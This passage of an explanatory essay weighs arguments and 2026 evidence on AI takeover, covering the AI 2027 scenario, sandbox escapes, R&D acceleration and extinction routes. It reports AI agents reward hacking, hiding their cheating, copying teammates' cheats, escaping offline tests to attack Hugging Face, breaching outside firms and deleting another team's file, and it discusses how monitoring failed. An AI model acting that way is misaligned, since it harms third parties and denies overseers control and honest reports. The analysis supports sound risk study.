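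Yudkowsky has long criticised this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who split an event into stages rarely imagine fully that the earlier stages have happened, so they give the later ones too low a probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct chance of all three happening is about 36%, because once one step has happened, AI is probably hard to control and the other steps become more likely. Carlsmith's formula allows for this dependence, but people may still overlook it when they choose the numbers.

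A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, so it can give too low a total. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total of about 19%. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying the same factors for every route, because different routes depend on different factors. Misuse, for example, doesn't require an AI system to have the wrong goal. The total can also be too high if the chain leaves out a necessary step, such as the failure of other AI systems to intervene.

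### Many copies or one superior mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, or far better than the best people at nearly everything. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained the first AI as capable as a person could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

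If training an AI system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same amount of computing could run about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, it could run only about three million.

Karnofsky suggests that millions of AI copies could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and establish themselves on computers that people could not easily shut down. None of them would need to be cleverer than a capable person. However, they would all need to be working against people rather than for them, and Karnofsky assumes this to explore whether they could win.

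Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be built and don't think anyone can predict how it would defeat humanity. They compare this to playing a top chess program, where you can be confident that you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. But chess players start with equal forces. A good amateur can beat the best program if the program starts with only a king and a few pawns, and an AI that controls nothing except a conversation with its user would start at an even greater disadvantage. The intelligence an AI would need to take over therefore depends on how much control people have already given it.

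### When the machines already have the weapons

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes people handing nearly everything over to AI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Its staff find evidence that their best model is misaligned, but a committee votes narrowly to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The model designs a successor loyal to it instead of to the company. The successor gives excellent advice, so the government comes to trust it.

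The United States and China then each let their AI run special economic zones in which robots build more robots and weapons, because each country fears falling behind. The two AI systems negotiate a peace deal that replaces both with a joint system, which secretly serves the machines. By 2030 robots no longer need human workers, and the joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes to slow down and the company builds safer models, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

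A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, and this ending depends on a wrong goal surviving from one model to the next. The order of events matters more than the details. Governments give the machines factories and armies, so the machines don't have to take either by force.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much difference this makes. If the five steps in the chain have chances of 50%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 30%, each assuming the steps before it, the total chance is 1.2%. If a government has already put AI in charge of its weapons and the factories that supply them, the chance of gaining the means to resist might rise from 20% to 90%, and the chance of winning from 30% to 80%. The total would then be 14.4%, twelve times as high, even though the machines' goals are no worse.

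A misaligned AI system that controls weapons would also be harder to correct than a misaligned chatbot, because soldiers might have to fight it before engineers could retrain it. The difficulty depends on how much the system controls. Software that recommends targets, such as Maven, cannot fire anything if people keep control of the launchers, and an army could stop supplying drones that rely on human crews for fuel and ammunition.

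### Cortés and his allies

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, suggests that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as "the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Other writers apply the comparison to AI systems acting for themselves. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within two and a half years he brought down an empire of millions.

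Steel, guns and horses helped Hernán Cortés, but they were not enough to defeat the Aztecs. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove his army out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of Spaniards. When he returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the city's population.

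An AI system might not need its own army if human factions competed for its help. Tlaxcala's leaders allied with Cortés because they saw him as a way to defeat the Aztecs, a rival they already feared. The Tlaxcalans won special privileges, but they and their descendants spent the next three centuries under Spanish rule. The two governments in *AI 2027* see their robot armies in much the same way as Tlaxcala's leaders saw Cortés.

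Disease fits the analogy less well, because Cortés neither planned nor understood the epidemic, and nothing guarantees an AI system similar luck. The Aztecs also knew nothing about Spain before the ships arrived, whereas people build AI systems, own the computers they run on and can test them thousands of times. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, since they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. He led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of the expedition's members eventually reached Mexico. The fall of Tenochtitlan is good evidence that a small force can bring down a divided and sick society, but much weaker evidence that superior intelligence would be enough to defeat a society without those weaknesses.

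### What AI systems have done so far

Plenty of evidence shows that AI agents do things nobody intended. Much of it concerns reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

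Such a wide range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. One of the strongest models cheated least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability.

Models sometimes conceal cheating as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests of five models, without prompting any of them to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and didn't always admit it when asked. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds because the detection software could miss some cheating. It also cautions that cheating does not amount to a human-like intention to deceive.

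Cheating can spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents who could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

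These agents seem to have been conforming rather than plotting. Many cited the cheat's earlier acceptance as a reason to think it was allowed, and adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks.

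The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found security flaws, reached the internet and improvised a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board within a week and 700 joined the attack.

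Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, treats the incident as evidence that superintelligent AI will pursue "its own interests". The agents' recorded reasoning supports a narrower conclusion. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Most had already got the right answer by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would notice the cheating. Their days of hacking did not improve their scores. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

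An agent that cheats on a task may have no aim beyond that task, just as a student who steals exam answers wants only a better mark. A takeover requires an aim that lasts for years and is worth an enormous risk. None of the agents' reported motives is nearly that lasting or strong.

The incident is still some evidence for the chain. Nobody intended the agents' goals, and they cooperated without permission. Some stopped their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group, a small example of power becoming useful. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Similar habits could be far more dangerous in a system with more power. If a defence system's score depended on officers' reports, the system might try to control the officers or what they wrote. Training that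 rewards cheating may also do wider damage. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) says the two companies' incidents differed in gravity and blames human error for Anthropic's. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. They mostly assumed that the real companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports no evidence that any model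 was pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and has asked the independent evaluator METR to review it.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped. Mythos 5 did real damage because it wrongly believed it was in a simulation, so a model can be dangerous without having a bad goal. But without a persistent goal, an accident like this would not become a bid for power.

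### Bodies, rivals and off switches

AI systems that seized power would still need people to supply electricity, chips and repairs. If they killed those workers, the systems would soon stop running, because today's robots cannot do the workers' jobs. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could pay or trick people into doing physical work for them. Dictators also depend on farmers and engineers but still rule them. The need for human labor therefore protects people's lives more than their power, and, as Butler saw, it may not last.

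Another objection is that other AI systems would stop any that tried to take over. Vaid's experiments partly support this. In one, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only two after a second warning. But when warnings came after a cheat had become accepted, 82% of agents still cheated. In July, some of OpenAI's agents objected to the attack and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but OpenAI does not mention any that alerted its staff.

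Rival AI systems protect people most if they have different goals and roughly equal abilities. Copies of one model would add little protection, and even systems from rival countries could make a deal at people's expense, as they do in *AI 2027*. One system might also pull far ahead by speeding up AI research, as Amadori and colleagues describe. But turning better software into weapons and factories takes time, and a leading developer has to do it before its rivals react.

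People can defend themselves too, by isolating AI systems, monitoring them and switching them off. According to the software company MindStudio, Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion with its own tools and a Chinese AI model, which it used because leading commercial models refused to help analyse the attack. Delay often helps the defenders. If a system hiding a dangerous goal has a 5% chance of being found out each month, it has only a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year and a 5% chance of staying hidden for five. It may also be replaced by a newer model with different goals. These risks could lead it to act before it was ready, and a failed attempt would alert everyone to the threat.

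An off switch works only if people notice the danger and are willing to use the switch. An army in the middle of a war might not dare to switch off the system that directs its defences. Companies can miss the signs even without the pressure of war. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what the agents were doing. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its existing monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

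## Whether the loss would be gradual or rapid

OpenAI took years to build agents that could hack, but once a test gave them the opening, they broke into Hugging Face within days. "Fast" and "slow" can therefore describe how quickly AI improves, how quickly institutions hand it decisions, or how quickly control fails once somebody challenges a machine's decision.

AI progress, the handover of decisions to AI, and the loss of human control can each happen at a different speed. AI might improve enormously in a year while an energy ministry keeps its old software because the law requires a two-year tender. Even if AI stopped improving, the ministry might hand over the energy plan within months, using software already on sale, because a neighbouring country had done so. The speed at which control fails becomes visible only when the minister rejects a plan. Control hasn't failed if officials can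 still write another one, but if the last of those officials retired years ago, a handover that took twenty years could end in a crisis within a single winter.

A gradual loss would happen if people just keep handing decisions to machines, and today's rate of AI progress would be more than enough for that. A rapid loss depends much more on how fast AI improves, because the machines would have to be able to defeat people who resist them.

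### When AI does AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design better machines. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor training, so researchers can measure whether the companies' progress has sped up.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 assessing whether AI R&D there was accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025, measured mainly by an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

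*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

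If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and only software has sped up, software must now advance three times as fast to double the total. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

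Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same arithmetic shows that the other inputs strongly limit progress. If AI made researchers' work a hundred times faster and computing power grew as before, software would advance ten times as fast. Overall progress would be only about five and a half times as fast, though that is still more than five years of progress in one. These figures don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find, which would slow progress further.

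OpenAI's figures show where people are still needed in AI research. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. In a second post with the same title, published in November, OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, double the March figure. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

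Tasks that are hard to automate could come to limit everything else. In the extreme case, described in a comment on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, researchers spend half their time on work other than coding and output needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, so even instant coding can only double output. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found a faster trend on three measures since the arrival of models that reason step by step, but no acceleration on a fourth.

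### Why adoption might stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to take decades to transform the economy, as they did. A new model has no effect on a hospital until somebody builds a product with it, doctors learn to use the product, and the hospital reorganises its work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them.

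Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes slow the adoption of AI most where they do the most harm. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers also have to learn from real use, and they can't rush this when a mistake may kill someone. That is one reason self-driving cars took decades. As machines take over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, so that people keep control.

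The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe rules out a sudden handover across the whole economy, but not a gradual loss of control. A gradual loss requires human supervision to become a formality, which may already have happened in some military targeting, and their analysis explicitly excludes military AI. Most of the limits they describe also don't apply to AI companies, where the users are experts, the work takes place on computers, and failed experiments don't kill patients. Research could therefore accelerate for years before hospitals changed much.

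The two have since made clear that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine with some of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, which would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might come.

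Events since then support both sides. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October Ars Technica report on a study which found that programmers using coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet thinks it is totally wrong to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, since it lacks basic abilities to learn. But customers are buying AI at an accelerating rate, and electricity did not spread that way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold during 2026. However, revenue measures use, and a firm can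 use a lot of AI without letting it decide anything important.

### How long a billion robots would take

How long machines would go on needing human labour depends partly on how fast factories can build robots.

The number of robots would have to double 13.3 times to grow from 100,000 to one billion. That would take about 13 years if it doubled every year, or 3.3 years if it doubled every three months. A billion robots working nearly around the clock could put in roughly as many hours as the world's 3.6 billion or so workers, though they would replace those workers only if they could do the same jobs.

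The final doubling is the hardest, because it requires making as many robots as already exist. If the number doubled every year, factories would have to make 500 million robots in the last year, more than five times the world's current annual car production. If it doubled every three months, they would have to make 500 million in the last three months, more than twenty times the current rate of car production. Each robot, together with its share of the mines, power stations and factories, would have to produce another robot every three months. No industry of comparable complexity has grown so fast at that scale.

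Current production of humanoid robots is tiny by comparison. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025. That was several times the 2024 figure, but at 13,000 a year it would take almost eight years to make the 100,000 robots at which the calculation starts. Older kinds of robot are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, 9% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, the stock would take about 62 years to reach a billion, and most of these machines are arms fixed to a factory floor.

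Production can grow fast from a small base, and better AI might design factories that expand much faster than today's. Even so, the calculation makes it very hard to see how machines, however clever, could do without human labour within months. It is much less reassuring about a seizure of power, which can be over in days. Exponential growth also looks modest until late. If the number of robots doubled every three months, there would be only about 31 million fifteen months before there were a billion.

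### A slow handover that ends suddenly

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how a long handover could end abruptly. His account has two parts, and either could happen without the other.

The first half of Christiano's account concerns goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a machine to reduce reported crime than to make people safer, and easier to train one to make customers feel well informed than to inform them. As machines get better at pursuing these substitutes, the measured results keep improving while the things people care about fall behind. Police forces suppress complaints, and companies show profits that exist only on paper. Better measures help for a while. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with systems this good at producing favourable figures, and society loses its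 ability to control its own course, an ending Christiano called a whimper.

In the second half, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, since doing so gets it more work and trust. It would behave usefully for years. Meanwhile, governments and armies automate, until leaders find that they still hold office but no longer control their institutions. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts much of society at once. A few systems start acting against people's wishes, the disruption spreads, and other systems fail because conditions are now too different from those they were trained in. People cannot switch the systems off, because by then nobody can run the power grid or the food supply without them.

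Gradual change could produce such a cascade. Suppose each automated system has a one-in-ten chance of passing a failure to each system it connects to. With five connections per system, each failure causes half a further failure on average, and the whole chain involves about two systems. With eight connections, the chain involves about five systems, and with nine, about ten. With ten or more, the chain could keep growing until it runs out of systems. If institutions started at five connections per system and added one a year, breakdowns would get slightly worse for four years, and in the fifth year one could spread to every system.

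Evidence since 2019 supports the first half of Christiano's account better than the second. Reward hacking is almost exactly what he described in the first half, on a small scale. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat that a teammate had got away with, which shows that many systems can fail in the same way together. But nobody has found a deployed model that quietly seeks influence over years, and the second half depends on many such models surviving every test. The arithmetic also leaves out the circuit breakers, spare capacity and engineers that real networks have.

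### Whether people would notice in time

People would have longer to react if they lost control over twenty years rather than in a week. The extra time would make them safer only if they noticed the loss while they could still reverse it, and they may not.

Suppose an energy ministry has 1,000 officials who can plan the country's power supply without AI, and needs at least 200 of them in an emergency. It stops training replacements, and 15% of those remaining leave each year. After ten years, 197 are left, too few for an emergency. Nothing goes wrong that year because the software works as well as before. Prices may be lower than ever, and the minister still signs the plan. The ministry would discover the loss only if it tried to manage without the software, and it ordinarily has no reason to try.

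Even people who are looking for a warning can get it late. Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds meant to give notice that AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice the old pace, those four months would contain about eight months of progress. That same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

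The public had even less evidence. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace, and the acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included. METR's staff had not expected the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

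Slowness helps when a loss shows up early and people can easily undo it. A city that regrets letting software set bus routes can hire planners again. Slowness helps less with losses that harm nobody until a crisis, such as fading skills. A society may be safer from these if it suffers a small, visible failure early. Christiano's account is bleak because people patch the early failures in it. Each patch removes the visible problem, so people no longer have that reason to ask whether they could still manage without the machines.

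### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of rapid change sharpened in November 2026, but they concern different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on the forecasting group Sentinel and others. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Forbes Australia reported on Christiano's appearance at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In September, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

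| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, moved forward from 2031 |
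| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Above 10% within a decade |

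Only the last two rows are about people losing control or dying. The others are about what AI will be able to do, and a person could accept Christiano's one-in-three estimate while thinking that such a system would probably obey its owners. Christiano is less confident that it would. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Hubinger judges current models to be low-risk.

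These forecasts are not independent either, because several rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason for their change of mind, and Cotra's argument also rests on it. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several forecasts would be wrong for the same reason. Even with its most aggressive settings, the AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR found. The world may be changing faster than anyone modelled, or METR's measurement may be too high. The group can't yet say with confidence where its model went wrong.

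The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, hardly changed the group's dates. Less than three months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead all expected automated research in 2027. The dates could move by at least as much again, in either direction.

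People outside the AI industry are also concerned. In a survey of current and former US officials, dozens put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of those surveyed serve or have served in the Defense Department. Officials' knowledge of how governments delegate decisions doesn't make them good at forecasting AI.

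### What past forecasts suggest

In the past two years, most people who forecast AI's abilities underestimated them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd thinks AI solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

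The *AI 2027* scenario was a little too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

Forecasts about the economy have a different record. Most forecasters, Todd among them, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a handful of prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four failures concerned work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence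 are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy, but they fit the pattern in Todd's much larger set, where people underestimated how fast AI would improve and often overestimated how fast it would replace workers.

That pattern gives some reason to take seriously the forecasts that capable AI will arrive soon, and to be more sceptical of the inference that institutions will hand everything over to it in the same year. It offers little guidance about how fast humans would lose control, because no forecast about that has yet reached the date when it could be checked.

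### What would favour one route over the other

The AI Futures Project's forecast can be tested early. If AI-driven acceleration continues through 2027 and spreads from well-specified tasks to choosing research directions, the case for a rapid route becomes much stronger. That case weakens if researchers' work keeps getting faster but models improve no faster, because experiments or computing power limit progress. By the end of 2027, a company should be able to say whether it would rather lose its human researchers than its AI.

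To show that machines were likely to seize power, investigators would need to find models pursuing the same hidden aim across unrelated tasks and over long periods. None of the incidents of 2026 revealed this, and faster research alone would not show it. A government that put AI in charge of both weapons and the factories that make them would raise the danger sharply, even if models stopped improving. If robot numbers doubled every few months, machines would need people for less time.

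The signs of a gradual loss would be less dramatic than those of a rapid one. Ministries and armies would approve nearly every proposal their software made, including wrong ones inserted as a test. Exercises in working without AI would fail, or officials would stop holding them because they were too disruptive. Labour's share of income would fall across most occupations while total wages still rose. All of this could happen in a decade when AI hardly improved. If firms and governments regularly took decisions back from machines and managed well afterwards, that would be evidence against a gradual loss, but so far hardly anyone has recorded how often this happens.

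## Whether loss of control ends in extinction, poverty or comfort without power

A plan that the energy minister can no longer reject may still heat every home. People who lose control no longer decide what happens to them, but what happens could be good or bad. According to premise 5, people without influence survive only if their survival suits the machines or the machines' few owners. The premise alone does not show that human survival would not suit those machines or owners.

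### Three endings and a test for permanence

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never regain the capacity to build a viable civilisation, even one quite unlike today's. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and rich but have permanently lost their influence. A disaster that killed billions would fit none of these categories if the survivors could still rebuild and govern themselves.

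Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Under the test that Sienicki and Sienicki propose, anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why people would remain unable to recover. It isn't enough to show that the loss has lasted a long time or that people have failed to recover by some date. Suppose the energy ministry's last experienced planners have retired. The loss is temporary, however serious, if the ministry could train new ones within ten years and nobody would stop it, but it might be permanent if machines ran the colleges and the police and would prevent the training.

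Even a small yearly chance of recovery adds up. If a powerless humanity had a 1% chance each year of regaining its influence, its chance of still being powerless after 500 years would be below 1%. For the loss to last, the yearly chance has to fall almost to zero and stay there. Human regimes have never managed this, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could, because software can preserve a goal exactly and does not age. The paper does not estimate how likely this is.

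Sienicki and Sienicki also show how the endings enter a calculation. Let *p* be the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *q* the chance of avoiding all three endings if it happens, and *s* the chance of reaching one of them without any such catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent ending is then

*p* × (1 − *q*) + *s*.

With invented values of 20% for *p*, 90% for *q* and 5% for *s*, the total is 7%, mostly from *s*. Seed stores and shelters would raise *q* but would not help against a quiet, comfortable loss of influence.

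### Why machines might kill people after winning

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system that had defeated everyone might still kill people, because those who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten it. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all indefinitely. One commenter replied that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the person eats.

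The reply works for a machine with overwhelming power. A weaker system that still faced armies might have no guards to spare, and might carry out threats to make people back down. The danger of deliberate killing is therefore probably greatest if the machines win only narrowly, although a weak system would also have some reason for restraint because it would need human allies.

Killing most people is also much easier than killing everyone. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the think tank RAND looked for ways AI could cause extinction, expecting to find none that was conclusive. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. The team concluded that engineered diseases could plausibly cause extinction, but only if the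 AI also found and killed the communities that had isolated themselves. The AI would need to intend to cause extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help it while hiding its actions, and keep running after society had collapsed.

The team studied nuclear war, disease and climate change, and thought that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. But industrial growth might, as a side effect, destroy the conditions people need to survive. Factories turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An extra 17,000 terawatts of heat would warm the surface by about 10°C, and melting ice would add to that. If machine industry doubled its energy use every year, drawing on nuclear power or on sunlight collected in space, it would reach that level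 in about a decade. This could happen without any intent to kill people, if the machines gave human survival too little weight to slow down or build elsewhere.

War between machine-run powers is the third possible cause, and Paul Christiano, in his reply to Soares, considers it the most likely. A system with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a few days to protect people, but a system at war may lose everything by waiting. If two rivals each double their factories every month and one pauses for a month to save its farmland, it ends up with half as many factories as the other. Both might therefore destroy the farmland, even if both would have preferred to keep it. Soares doubts that such wars would last long, because he expects a single system to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly. They disagree about how evenly matched the machines would be, which nobody can yet measure.

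### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

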